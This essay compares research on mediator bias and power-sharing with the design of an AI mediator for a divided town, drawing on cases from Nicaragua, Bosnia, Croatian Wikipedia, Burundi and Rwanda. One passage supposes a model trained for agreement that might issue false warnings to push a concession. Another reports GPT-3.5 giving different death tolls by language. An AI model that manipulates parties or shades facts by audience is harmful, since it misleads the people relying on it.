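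In 1987, the resistance leaders asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open a channel to the government. The Moravians were closer to the resistance, but the Sandinista government accepted them because they had built good relations with it in the early 1980s. A commission of Moravian leaders and a Protestant relief charity ran the talks, and each session began with prayers and a Bible reading. At the first meeting, both sides promised to stop "offensive military action". They did not call this a ceasefire, which made it easier to move on to other subjects. The talks broke down three times before the parties agreed to a ceasefire later in 1988.

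Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, suggests two reasons why a mediator's ties to the parties can produce trust. Insiders can find out how determined each side is more easily than outsiders can. Insiders such as a local pastor also have to keep dealing with both sides afterwards, unlike a foreign diplomat who can go home, so they have a stronger reason not to lie.

Nicaragua is only one case, though, and much of the account comes from Lederach, who was on the mediation team. The Sandinistas had also admitted before the talks began that their policy on the coast was a mistake, which must have helped. When Svensson compared many conflicts, he found that insiders made a settlement more likely but tended to take on the easiest cases. The team in Nicaragua was not entirely local, since Lederach, its technical assistant, was a foreigner. He and Wehr also valued outsiders' distance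 from the parties, and they recommended combining outsiders with insiders.

### Why a peace-loving mediator may not be believed

Most mediators at some point warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. In a separate argument about taking sides, Kydd (2003) asks in *Which Side Are You On?* when the listener should believe that warning.

His model has two sides and a mediator. The first side is content with the way things are, and the second may not be. They act in this order:

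1. Chance determines how much a fight would cost the second side, and only the second side learns the answer. The mediator gets a hint, which is right more often than wrong.
2. The mediator tells the first side that the second is either likely or unlikely to fight. Talking costs nothing, and the first side can't check the hint.
3. The first side proposes a division of whatever they are arguing about. The second side accepts it or fights.

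Kydd assumes that the mediator loses something if the talks fail. The mediator may also care who gets what, which Kydd calls bias.

Suppose, using the values from his diagrams, that the sides are dividing 100 points, of which the first now holds 60 and the second 40. If they fought, the first side could expect 40 points minus costs of 30, and the second 60 points minus a cost between 0 and 40. The second side would rather fight than keep its 40 points if its cost is below 20, so the chance that it is willing to fight is one half. The mediator's hint is right 60% of the time.

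The first side's best offer is 50 points if it believes the second is unlikely to fight, and about 58 if it believes the second is likely to fight. The table shows the resulting risk of conflict, given what the mediator privately knows.

| The mediator's hint | Risk after saying "unlikely to fight" | Risk after saying "likely to fight" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to fight | 20% | 3% |
| Likely to fight | 30% | 5% |

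Whatever the hint, the risk is lower if the mediator says the second side is likely to fight, so a mediator who only wants peace would always say this. The first side can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

A mediator who favours the first side can have a reason to be honest. Let b be how much the mediator cares about the first side's share, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as the first side does. The mediator's payoff is bx if the first side ends up with x, and bp − c if there is a fight, where p is the first side's chance of winning and c is the harm the fight does to the mediator. With Kydd's values of 0.4 for p and 0.3 for c, the mediator is honest after both hints only if b is between about 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator with a lower b exaggerates the danger to get a deal, and one with a higher b hides it to prevent a concession. A mildly sympathetic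 mediator, with a b of 0.5, is therefore no more credible than a neutral one.

But a mediator who is believed doesn't always make conflict less likely. In this example, an honest mediator warns the first side half the time and reassures it half the time, and the average risk of conflict is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The honest advice only helps the first side make slightly better offers. Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely, and in his model it does in some cases where the first side would otherwise have offered nothing.

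Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's generals to withdraw from the Falkland Islands by telling them that Britain would fight. This was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and General Galtieri didn't believe him. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milošević of Serbia that NATO might invade Kosovo. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. But Kydd cites another scholar who doubts that Russia still shared Milošević's aims or that the threat of invasion mattered much.

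The Falklands also provide a counterexample. Zartman reports that Switzerland, though unbiased, made no progress there, while a later, democratic Argentine government sought American help because the United States was close to Britain and could bring it to the negotiating table. The same closeness had made American warnings less credible to Argentina.

### What the statistics can settle

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) disputes the idea that only a biased mediator can be honest. Kydd's neutral mediator doesn't care about the terms of a deal. Rauchhaus points out that a mediator can also be impartial by preferring a settlement between the two under discussion. This mediator cares about the terms as well as peace, so it won't support just any deal to avoid a fight. In the town, a mediator who wanted a fair route would be more credible than one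 who only wanted the argument to stop.

Rauchhaus tested this on the SHERFACS dataset, which divides each dispute into phases and rates third parties' bias on a five-point scale. He found that mediators who supplied information were highly effective, more so than third parties who used coercion, and that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones.

Svensson, by contrast, found that in civil wars between 1989 and 2003, mediators biased towards the government were particularly good at achieving settlements. His explanation concerns promises more than warnings. A government that recognises a rebel group gives up something it may not get back, and worries that the rebels will exploit this. A mediator on the government's side gives it some protection.

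Which side a mediator favors also affects what the deal contains. In Svensson's comparison of peace agreements, mediators close to the rebels were more likely than neutral ones to produce political power-sharing and security guarantees from outsiders. Those close to the government more often produced regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side. He considers biased mediators' agreements better in some respects, but warns that the amnesties can let human rights abusers go free.

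The two results may not contradict each other, because governments and rebels differ from pairs of states. Rauchhaus and Svensson also measure bias largely through ties, whereas Kydd's theory is about preferences. In Rauchhaus's data, the ratings draw partly on aid, public statements and past relations, while Svensson uses a mediator's earlier support for one side. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) describes a further distinction, drawn by the political scientist Burcu Savun in 2008, between absolute and relative bias. Absolute bias is closeness to one side, whatever the mediator's relationship with the other. Relative bias compares the two relationships, and Savun argues that it matters more. By that standard, the Moravian pastors were less biased than their closeness to the Miskito suggests.

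Menninga notes that mediators usually get the cases that the parties couldn't settle alone, so a low success rate may reflect hard cases instead of poor mediation. The statistics are good enough to reject the rule that a mediator must have no ties, but they don't establish that a biased mediator is generally better, and none of them concerns a dispute over a single street.

Knowledge may matter more than either property. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that the most effective mediators are experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well and have connections with civil society. But people often gain knowledge and sympathy together. Kydd observes that Haig had worked with British officials for years, which allowed him to judge Britain's intentions but also made the Argentines distrust him.

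### Equal treatment and the first speaker

A mediator who has no ties and favours nobody can still run a process that helps one side. In 1991, Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin examined neutrality in community mediation, where the parties usually speak in turn. They found that the first speaker had an advantage, being able to define the problem and present the other party as its cause. The second speaker then has to answer the accusation instead of telling a separate story.

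If A spoke first in the town, its representative might say that B wanted to end a tradition. B's representative would probably start by denying any hostility to tradition, and the discussion might never return to worship. An AI system can avoid this problem by asking everybody to write privately at the same time, as the Habermas Machine does. But the wording of the council's question can have the same effect as a first speech. Asking "Should the procession move?" instead of "Where should the procession go?" implies that the old route is normal.

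Unequal power creates another difficulty. Svensson points out that treating a government and a rebel group identically may weaken the group with fewer resources, while helping that group looks like taking its side. In Sri Lanka, Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation so that the rebels could take part effectively, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as partial. A might make the same complaint if the council paid for a translator or an adviser for C.

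### What kind of party an AI system is

An AI system has no relatives in A, B or C, but its maker has staff, customers and a home government whose laws it must obey. If that government supports one side in a conflict, people on the other side may distrust the system even when its answers are fair. The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue described earlier ran on an American platform and used OpenAI's models, so its organisers couldn't offer participants a technology with no home country.

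The system also lacks the insider's main reason for honesty, and it won't have to live with the agreement. Its maker has a reputation to protect, but one small town has little effect on that reputation, and the maker may replace the model before anybody discovers a mistake.

An AI mediator that takes no side could resemble the mediator Kydd distrusts most. Suppose a developer trains a system to draft statements that as many people as possible will endorse, and the system tells A that B will block the street unless A gives up the music. The warning may be accurate, but A has a reason to ignore it, because a system trained to produce agreement might give the same warning even if it were false. Giving the system a friendly tone and no opinion about the route would not make the warning more credible.

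Unlike a human mediator, a developer can split the job between two models, one that drafts statements and another that forecasts how each community will react. The developer would score the second model only on accuracy and publish its instructions and past forecasts. If the model had predicted that B would reject twenty drafts and B had accepted twelve of them, A would know to discount the model's next warning. This works for drafts that people vote on but less well for threats, because if A concedes after a warning, nobody learns whether B would have blocked the street.

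Another possibility is a system that openly takes a side. Stray and colleagues leave this to future work, but suggest that people might broadly trust an AI system even if it openly favors a particular view. Kydd's argument supports a more limited version, in which each community has its own adviser. If community A's adviser shares A's aims and still recommends a concession, A has a better reason to listen. A would have to choose and control the adviser itself, because a label such as "A's assistant" wouldn't prove how the model was trained. The advisers would also need reliable information about the other communities. If each learned mainly from its own side's texts, it might only repeat what its users already believed.

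### One conflict in two languages

An AI system can give different answers to the same question in different languages. Its training text contains far more of some languages than others, and writers in each language may describe the same event differently.

Daniel Kazenwadel and Christoph Steinert tested this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They asked it in Hebrew and Arabic how many people had died in particular airstrikes in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in Turkish and Kurdish about airstrikes in the Turkish-Kurdish conflict. Its estimates were about 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. It also sometimes gave evasive answers that denied an attack had happened, which made the difference larger.

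This is more serious than a difference in tone, because the number of deaths is a fact. An Israeli and a Palestinian could each ask the same system in good faith and leave with different beliefs, and neither would see the other's answer. A search engine can also return different articles in different languages, but the reader can see who published them.

The same problem can affect answers about territory. Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch assembled questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them, and found that a model's answer could depend on the language of the question. Both studies used models that are now old, so their figures don't describe current systems. But their method is a simple test, and the council should run it on any system before adopting it and after every update. The council would ask each question in every local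 language, translate the answers into a common language and have people from all three communities compare them.

Making the answers identical won't be enough if the shared answer comes mostly from texts in A's language. B could then get a consistent account that leaves out what only B's writers recorded. The developer should look for sources in the smaller languages before it makes the answers match.

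### Whether people trust a machine's proposal

People judge a proposal partly by who made it. In a 2002 study, Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross showed Israeli Jews a peace proposal that Israeli negotiators had written. Participants liked it less when the researchers attributed it to Palestinians. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation.

An AI mediator might avoid some of this by proposing a compromise that comes from neither side. B could then accept a new timetable for the procession without appearing to give in to A. The advantage would disappear if B's residents thought A's councillors had written the mediator's instructions, or that its developer shared A's outlook.

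The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue offers indirect evidence. Konya and colleagues believed they had to build trust in everyone's good faith before a joint dialogue was possible, and that people had to be able to take part fully in their own language. Participants endorsed the AI-drafted statements, but only after people from all sides had checked the drafts, and the participants knew the organisation that had invited them. Participants may therefore have trusted the people involved more than the model. If so, a council that bought the same software but skipped the reviews shouldn't expect the same result.

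### What can go wrong under local control

If the council distrusts outsiders and hands the system over entirely to local people, a small group of them could take control of it, as happened on Croatian-language Wikipedia. Volunteers write and run each language edition of Wikipedia, and administrators among them can block editors and protect pages from changes. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to promote nationalist views.

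Their treatment of the Second World War was especially misleading. The Ustaša regime, an ally of Nazi Germany, murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma at the Jasenovac concentration camp. The Croatian edition played this down and described Jasenovac as a collection and labour camp, and the administrators blocked editors who objected. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised pupils and students not to use the site, but the group kept control for another seven years.

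In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an inquiry confirming that a group with an ideological agenda had captured Croatian Wikipedia. The administrators were insiders with the language, local knowledge and years of commitment, but they did not represent the many Croatian speakers who disagreed with them. Wikipedia also has separate Bosnian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian editions, although speakers can largely understand one another. Editors who lost an argument on the Croatian edition could move to another, which left fewer people to challenge the group.

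The insiders in Nicaragua had to keep the trust of both sides, because a side that stopped trusting them would have stopped talking to them. The Croatian administrators didn't need that trust, because they could exclude their critics and continue. Local control of an AI mediator would be dangerous for the same reason if one faction could choose the sources, write the instructions and remove anyone who complained. Giving each community a separate system would make such control easier, since nobody from community B would read what A's system told A.

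### Insiders from each side, with an outside tool

Research on human mediators supports combining insiders and outsiders. Svensson thinks coalitions of biased and neutral mediators can be particularly effective. Menninga tested a related idea on attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams were more likely to reach an agreement if they included mediators biased towards each side. In theory, each side then has an ally who can pass on credible information and protect that side if the other breaks its promises.

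The benefit appeared only in small teams. Large teams can send mixed messages or leave the work to one another, as happened in Burundi. Balance also affected whether an agreement stopped the violence, but in ways Menninga didn't expect, so success shouldn't be measured only by whether the parties sign.

In the town, an outside developer could supply the system, and two reviewers from each community could check its work. The six reviewers would see the questions before residents did, compare answers across languages and correct the description of their own community's case. They could object to a statement about another community, but not delete it. An outside editor would keep the record of established facts and explain publicly why they kept or removed any disputed sentence. The editor shouldn't also rule on vetoes, because a community that lost a dispute over wording would then doubt those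 rulings too.

The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue is a useful precedent because the organisers kept their own language neutral without making the participants do the same. Konya and colleagues left words such as "occupation" out of their account, although they recognised that the term has an established legal meaning and matters greatly to many participants. They wanted any political positions to come from the participants, who went on to demand an end to the occupation.

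Reviewers can be captured too. If the council appointed all six by majority vote, A's councillors could choose the most compliant people from B and C. If the reviewers chose their own successors, a small group could stay in charge for a decade, as in Croatia. Fixed terms and a rule that no community's reviewers can remove another's would help. The council should also let any resident see what the reviewers changed and appeal to somebody outside the town. Reviewers from B who approve an unpopular sentence may have to defend it to their neighbours, so they need time to consult people before they sign.

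## Deciding who counts as a community

A council that appoints two reviewers from each of three communities has decided that the town has three communities. Some residents might disagree. Community A could contain two sects that worship separately, and a child with one parent from A and one from B might not want to pick either. Whoever draws up the list can change which draft wins, even if nobody's opinion of the drafts changes.

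### How the list changes the result

The council compared three drafts earlier. P keeps the old route and adds stewards, Q moves the procession to the edge of town, and R alternates between the two routes. When communities A, B and C have equal weight, Q has the highest average approval. The council could instead merge B and C into one community of minorities, or keep them separate and split A into two sects whose members have the same opinions. The table shows each draft's equally weighted average approval under each list of communities.

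| Draft | A, B and C | B and C merged | A split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 48.3% | 58.8% | 60% |
| Q | 61.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| R | 55% | 55% | 55% |

P wins under both new lists. Merging B and C leaves A as one of two groups, and splitting A makes it two of four, so either change raises A's share of the total weight from a third to half. A majority that fails to secure population weighting could therefore get most of what it wanted by arguing for a different list of groups.

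Lowest-group approval also depends on how the council lists the groups, even though R scores highest on it under all three lists. A group's approval rate lies between the rates of its parts, so splitting a group can lower a draft's score but never raise it. Suppose 65% of A's larger sect, which makes up 45% of the town, approve of R, but only 25% of the smaller sect, which makes up 15%, do. A's overall approval of R is still 55%, but if the council lists the sects separately, R's score drops to 25%. If the two sects approve of the other drafts at the same rates as each other, Q then wins with 30%, although most of the town doesn't approve of it. Anyone who wants to defeat a draft can look for a subgroup that dislikes it and ask the council to list that subgroup separately.

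With vetoes, merging hurts the smallest community most. If 90% of B and 10% of C approve of the detour through C's streets, 70% of the merged community approves, and C can't block it. Splitting A into its two sects has less effect than it does on the equal average, because one veto was already enough to block a draft. The second veto matters only if the sects disagree, in which case the smaller sect can block a compromise that most of A and everybody in B and C accept.

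A council that wants to protect communities will have to define them at some point, even though a few rules seem to need no list of communities. A headcount requires only a list of residents, but it doesn't protect a permanent minority. Under a proportional veto, any group of like-minded people can combine, but the council still has to decide whose drafts go into the pool.

### Naming groups or letting them form

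Communities can assign reviewers, as well as vetoes, by corporate rules, which name groups in advance, or by liberal rules, which let groups form themselves. In our town of 10,000, a corporate rule would give reviewers to A, B and C. A liberal rule might give one reviewer to any 500 residents who sign up together. Mixed families could then have a reviewer if enough of them wanted one, and so could people who want to abolish all processions.

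However, the liberal rule has a disadvantage for B and C. If everyone signed up with their own community, A could form twelve groups, B six and C two, which would bring back population weighting. Research on power-sharing states points to a similar trade-off. Grbavac's *The Discrimination of the "Others" in Bosnia and Herzegovina* cites a 2020 study by Andreas Juon, which found that very small minorities tend to be better included under liberal rules than under corporate ones. But liberal rules can widen the gap between the majority and all the minorities.

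### Bosnia's "Others"

Bosnia shows how corporate rules affect people who belong to none of the listed groups. Its constitution, part of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as the three "constituent peoples". Each group has one member of the presidency and five seats in the upper house of parliament. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) gives their shares of the population in the 2013 census as 50% Bosniak, 31% Serb and 15% Croat. In practice, the groups therefore have equal weight despite their different sizes, and Croats have more than three times as many upper-house seats per person as Bosniaks.

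The constitution calls everybody else "Others". They made up 3.7% of the population in 2013, about 130,000 people, and include Roma, Jews, people of mixed parentage and people who don't want an ethnic label. None of them can serve in the presidency or the upper house. Before the war, Bosnia had a seven-member presidency with a seat for this category.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rules. Finci was Bosnia's ambassador to Switzerland when the European Court of Human Rights decided *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), but the rules barred him from standing for president. The court accepted that the rules had once served the aim of restoring peace. The ceasefire in 1995 was fragile, and no agreement was possible without the three peoples. The court thought this could explain why other communities were absent from the talks, "without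 necessarily justifying" their absence.

By 2009 the court no longer considered the exclusion proportionate. The former enemies had merged their armies, and Bosnia had promised European institutions that it would revise its election law. The court also reasoned that Bosnia could share power without shutting the Others out completely. It didn't ask Bosnia to adopt simple majority rule.

The Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutions, suggested one alternative: no more than one member of the presidency should come from the same people or from the Others. This cap prevents any group from dominating but doesn't reserve seats for particular groups. The commission noted as a drawback that a candidate could win more votes than a rival and still lose the seat because someone from the same group had already been elected.

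The council could cap each of the three communities at two of its six reviewers. A resident who belonged to none of them could then serve. But the six might be two from A, two from B and two with no community, leaving C without a reviewer. To prevent that, the council could reserve one seat each for A, B and C and leave the other three open, subject to the same cap.

### Later cases

The court has since ruled in favour of other people whom the constitution excludes. Azra Zornić (2014) identified only as a citizen of Bosnia, and another applicant (2016) was Albanian. Two further cases, from 2016 and 2020, concerned members of the named peoples who were excluded because of where they lived. A Bosniak can't represent the mainly Serb region in the presidency, and a Serb can't represent the other region. Listing a community therefore doesn't include all its members if the rules also tie it to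 a particular place.

Slaven Kovačević brought a different complaint in 2022, arguing that the rules discriminated against him as a voter because he couldn't vote for the candidates he preferred. A smaller panel of judges agreed in 2023, but the court's Grand Chamber rejected the case in June 2025. It held that he hadn't shown that the rules harmed him directly enough and that he had abused the right to apply, partly by making offensive accusations against judges.

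In the court's *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the applicant was a member of the lower house, which has no ethnic requirements for membership. Two colleagues nominated him for its leadership, but the house refused to vote on the nomination because he hadn't declared himself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb. The court found discrimination. It did so again in *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026), which concerned the posts of president and vice-president of one of Bosnia's regions. On the same day, it rejected two broader challenges to the political system, according to N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026).

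Bosnia still hasn't carried out the 2009 judgment. Oslobođenje's *Izraelski Haaretz uoči izbora u BiH* (2026) reports that Finci was still waiting shortly before this year's elections. The parties of the three peoples would have to agree to a change that weakens their own guarantees, so a list that helps to end a war can be very hard to revise afterwards. If the council names A, B and C in an AI system's rules, it should give the list an expiry date and say how another group can ask to join.

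### When people choose their own label

The Bosnian government's lawyer answered the charge of exclusion by telling the court that ethnic affiliation in Bosnia "is not an objective category", since citizens can choose a group and change it whenever they wish (Euronews, 2024). This is legally correct, because the constitution contains no test of ethnicity. Finci could therefore have stood for president by calling himself a Croat, but that is not a good reason to consider the rule fair. The Venice Commission had warned in 2005 that the system forced some people to identify artificially with one of the three peoples.

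Politicians can also get around the quotas because they choose their own label. Grbavac describes how members of the larger groups declare themselves Others, or members of whichever group still has an empty seat. Kovačević once identified as a Croat to fill a seat on Sarajevo's city council.

Bosnia's regional parliaments reserve seats for Others, but the Others rarely decide who gets them. In the larger region, ten local assemblies choose most of these representatives from among their own members. A party needs 3% of the vote to enter an assembly, and in six of the ten areas the Others make up less than 3% of the population. Unless their turnout was unusually high, they couldn't elect anyone there even if they all voted for the same party. Grbavac concludes that voters from the local majority almost always elect the Others' representatives.

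The Others also have little reason to vote together. The 2013 census recorded 12,583 Roma in this category, along with 37,110 people who called themselves simply Bosnian, 27,055 who refused to answer and 76 who gave their identity as Jedi. A seat for "everyone else" treats all of them as one community, though only the census form groups them together. If the council adds a fourth box marked "other", it should not assume that the people who tick it share one opinion.

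The town could have a similar problem if people registered under the wrong community. C has 1,000 members. If 500 people from A registered as C, they would make up a third of the registered group. A draft that all 500 approved would then need approval from only 250 of C's real members to meet the 50% minimum there. Equal group weight gives people a reason to do this, because each person's opinion counts for more in a small community.

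Checking people's religion or ancestry would prevent some of this fraud, but it would let an official decide who is really a member of C. Grbavac suggests borrowing a rule from South Tyrol in Italy, where people can change their declared group only once every ten years. A shorter restriction would suit the town. Residents could declare a community freely, but a new declaration would take effect only after the current dispute ended.

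### Burundi and Rwanda

Some governments try to avoid these problems by refusing to recognise ethnic groups. Burundi and Rwanda make a useful comparison because both have a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, and both have suffered mass killings along that divide. *Minorities and mistrust* (King and Samii, 2017) describes their ethnic and material conditions as nearly identical.

Burundi's 2005 constitution, adopted after a civil war, set quotas of 60% Hutu and 40% Tutsi in the National Assembly. Tutsi make up roughly 15% of the population by most estimates, so their quota lies between population weighting and an equal split. The constitution also gives three seats to the Twa, a much smaller group, and requires at least 30% of members to be women. Rwanda's 2003 constitution, by contrast, committed the state to eradicating ethnic divisions. People there can be prosecuted under laws against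 genocide ideology merely for referring to Hutu or Tutsi identity.

In *Why recognizing different ethnic groups is good for peace* (Oxford University Press, 2020), King and Samii compare Burundi, which uses ethnic quotas, with Rwanda, which bans ethnic recognition. Ethnic differences had come to matter less in Burundi's political alliances, while deep mistrust between the groups persisted in Rwanda. This is nearly the opposite of the hardening we might expect from quotas and the softening we might expect from a ban. One explanation is that under quotas each party has to find both Hutu and Tutsi candidates, which makes ethnicity less useful for telling the parties apart.

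Burundi still had a violent political crisis in 2015, after its president sought a third term, so the quotas didn't bring lasting peace. Burundi and Rwanda had earlier taken the opposite approaches. Rwanda's governments officially recognised ethnic groups before the genocide of 1994, while Burundi's governments had avoided recognising them before mass violence there. Two countries are too few to show which policy is safer.

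### Recognition in 57 countries

For their 2020 book, *Diversity, Violence, and Recognition*, King and Samii collected 86 peace settlements, constitutions and constitutional amendments from 57 countries that had violent conflict between 1990 and 2012. They counted a document as recognising ethnic groups if it named several of them as making up the population. A general ban on discrimination didn't count. According to FHI 360's *Book review*, 43% of the documents met this definition.

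Their theory is that recognition has two effects. First, it can reassure groups that they have a place in the state, and it makes it easier to check whether they are getting their share of resources. Second, it makes it easier for politicians to mobilise people along ethnic lines, which helps the largest group most. A leader from the largest group gains from both effects. A leader from a minority may fear that recognition will help the larger groups unite against the government.

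As the theory predicts, governments led by someone from the largest group recognised ethnic groups in 60% of cases, compared with 24% for governments led by someone from a smaller group. Rwanda, where a mainly Tutsi movement took power in 1994, fits this pattern.

King and Samii then compared changes in political violence, democracy and income per person in countries that adopted recognition with changes in countries that did not. On average, countries that recognised ethnic groups went on to have less violence, stronger economies and more inclusive politics. But this result came from countries with a leader from the largest group, especially where ethnicity had been important in the conflict. Under minority leaders, recognition made no clear difference to violence.

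This is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, but governments choose whether to recognise groups, and a government that feels secure may be both more willing to do so and less likely to face another war. The comparison over time accounts for constant differences between countries, but not for the possibility that a government was already becoming more secure.

King and Samii's definition of recognition is also broad. They didn't record which groups a document recognised, so Bosnia counts as having recognition even though its constitution leaves out the Others. Their study therefore can't show whether a list that omits some people works as well as a complete one.

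Ethiopia is a warning about recognizing groups under minority leaders. A government led by politicians from Tigray, a small region, gave rights to every "Nation, Nationality and People" in the country. King and Samii wrote in May 2020 that mistrust persisted, but that the factions might never have worked together without recognition. Six months later, war broke out between Tigray's leaders and a new federal government.

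The study concerns national constitutions after armed conflict, and an AI system's list of groups may have much smaller effects. If the findings apply to our town at all, they give some support to naming the communities, because A is the largest group and controls the council. They would give less support if C had taken over the council and wanted to recognise A and B.

### Groups named in advance and groups found by software

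The organisers of an AI consultation can name the groups, as in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, or let software infer them from votes, as Community Notes does.

Konya and colleagues explain that having only two sides in the dialogue could have marginalised Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. Making them a third side gave them a third of the weight in the equal-power scores, although they were only seven of the 71 people in the final vote. The seven would have had about 17% of the weight if the organisers had grouped all Palestinians together, and about 6% if they had grouped people by citizenship.

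The organisers had to know the region well enough to see that a third side existed, because no formula could have determined which of these figures was right. Software based only on votes might have grouped the seven with the other Palestinians on most questions and hidden what is particular about their position.

Measuring approval by community also hides disagreement within each one. Suppose 55% of C approves of a draft, and C has equal numbers of men and women. Approval could be 85% among the men and 25% among the women. If C's leaders are all men, everyone in the negotiations may miss this gap. The council should check results for women and men within each community and investigate large gaps. It needn't give every subgroup a veto, because then almost any draft would fail.

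People who disagree with most of their community have a related problem. A resident of A who dislikes the procession counts towards A's total, where the majority easily outvotes them. A child of parents from A and B has to choose one community or register as neither. The council could let people name two communities and count half of their vote in each, so that nobody had to choose between their parents' communities. But if the communities had equal weight and different sizes, one half-vote could still be worth more than the other.

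Groups found from votes suit these people better, because the software groups them by opinion instead of parentage. It could put A's dissenters with the people they agree with. But this can weaken a real community's protection. Suppose a fifth of A's members, or 12% of the town, usually vote like B. The software would combine them with B's 30% to make a cluster of 42%. If all of A's dissenters approved a draft and only 30% of B's members did, half the cluster would approve. The draft would pass a 50% test even though most of B rejected it.

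The clusters also depend on the questions the council asks. If it asked mainly about parking and rubbish collection, the software might divide the town into drivers and non-drivers. It could then find a draft about the procession that both clusters liked but B hated. If C had only a few participants, their votes might be too few to form a cluster.

The council should use named groups for guarantees such as the 50% minimum, then check clusters in the votes to see whether it has missed anyone. If a group that cuts across A, B and C keeps appearing, reviewers should find out who its members are and what they want. Before the vote, the council could also publish how the winner would change under a few other reasonable lists of groups. If merging two groups reverses the result, residents should know that the decision depends on how the council defined the groups.

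### The danger of keeping records

A system that uses named groups needs a record of which group each person belongs to. Such records can become dangerous. In Rwanda, Belgian colonial officials introduced identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. During the 1994 genocide, killers at roadblocks used the cards to identify Tutsi.

Even a less serious failure in a town's consultation could harm someone. An employer or an armed group could use a leaked list of C's members, especially if it also showed who had voted against the procession. Even published totals can reveal how individuals voted. If the results show women over 70 from C as a separate group and only two took part, their neighbours may be able to guess their votes. Konya and colleagues limited the personal information they requested from participants to keep them anonymous.

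Inferring groups from votes doesn't solve this problem, because the votes can reveal a person's community. Draft P is approved by 95% of A, 20% of B and 30% of C. A resident chosen at random has a 60% chance of belonging to A. If they approve of P, the chance rises to 86%, and if they don't, it falls to 9%. Answers to a few more questions would improve the guess. A developer who promises never to ask about religion may still hold a database that reveals it.

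The system should store votes separately from names, delete individual records once the council has checked the totals, and publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. That last precaution leaves the smallest groups out of the published results, so the outside editor could check their figures privately and report only whether those groups had a serious objection.

Asking residents which community they belong to can also affect their other answers. King and Samii cite research suggesting that merely mentioning groups can change how people see themselves. If a system begins by asking whether a resident is from A, B or C, the resident may answer the next questions as a loyal member of that community. The council could ask about community last and make the question optional.

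### A separate model for each community

If the town can't agree on how to weight its communities within one model, it could give each community its own model. This would be a form of group autonomy, as in power-sharing states. C's model could follow C's religious teaching and answer in C's dialect, and C could decide when to update it.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for this approach in *Societal and technological progress*, which compares progress to sewing a patchwork quilt that never stops growing. They argue that much work on AI alignment assumes that rational people would eventually agree on one set of moral views if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. This resembles the Jürgen Habermas idea that gave the Habermas Machine its name. Leibo and colleagues consider the assumption optional and doubtful. They treat lasting disagreement as normal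 and think AI systems should help people live with it.

They think a system should behave in ways that suit its setting and the community it serves, adjust as norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one. They warn that a single standard for everyone could provoke resistance and erode trust. C might more readily accept an AI system it had helped shape than one that reflected the average preferences of a town where A has the majority.

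Their argument doesn't depend on proving that moral views never converge. The council needs an answer about this summer's procession, so agreement among A, B and C after a century of discussion would come too late. The argument is weaker when communities have to decide together. C can consult its own model about how to hold its festival, but three models with different views of the detour don't settle the council's decision.

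The main objection to separate models is that they could deepen the division they were meant to manage. Each community's errors could go uncorrected, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. The Venice Commission similarly warned that under Bosnia's institutions, people would judge every issue by whether it favoured their own group rather than whether it served the common good.

Separate models also bring back the question of who belongs to each community. If the developer trained C's model on what C's leaders said, a woman in C who disagreed with them would get their views whenever she asked for advice. A mixed family might have to choose between two models that each treated one parent as an outsider. The town's Others would have no model unless somebody paid for a fourth.

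These objections apply most strongly to models that people can't leave or inspect. Leibo and colleagues don't propose sealing communities off from one another, and their image of a quilt implies that somebody sews the patches together. The town could share one record of facts and one system for joint decisions, with optional versions for each community's religious and cultural matters. Any resident should be able to use any version without registering as a member, and to see how the other versions describe their community. Each version should also flag questions that are answered differently elsewhere in town. The woman in C could then ask for a second opinion, and the council shouldn't keep any record that would let C's leaders find out.

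## What power-sharing has done for peace, and what carries over to AI

Many of the council's options for an AI system, such as vetoes and reserved places for reviewers, resemble arrangements in states that share power between communities. Before relying on that resemblance, the council needs to know whether those arrangements kept the peace, and whether they did so for reasons that also apply to AI.

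### Three families of rules

*Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) sorts power-sharing rules into three kinds. Inclusive rules make groups exercise power together, dispersive rules divide it between regions, and constraining rules limit what anyone who holds it can do.

| Family | Rules that count | Countries with high scores | An equivalent in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
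| Inclusive | Compulsory coalitions, mutual vetoes, reserved executive posts, reserved seats, mixed armed forces | Bosnia, Cyprus, Lebanon | Guaranteed committee seats for A, B and C |
| Dispersive | Regional control of taxes, schools and police; elected regional governments and parliaments; regional seats in the upper house | United States, Mexico, India | Each community runs its own ceremonies |
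| Constraining | Judicial review, secure terms for judges, a constitutional role for courts, religious freedom, bans on ethnic parties and on soldiers in parliament | Finland, Spain, Taiwan, Singapore | A court can stop the council from closing any place of worship |

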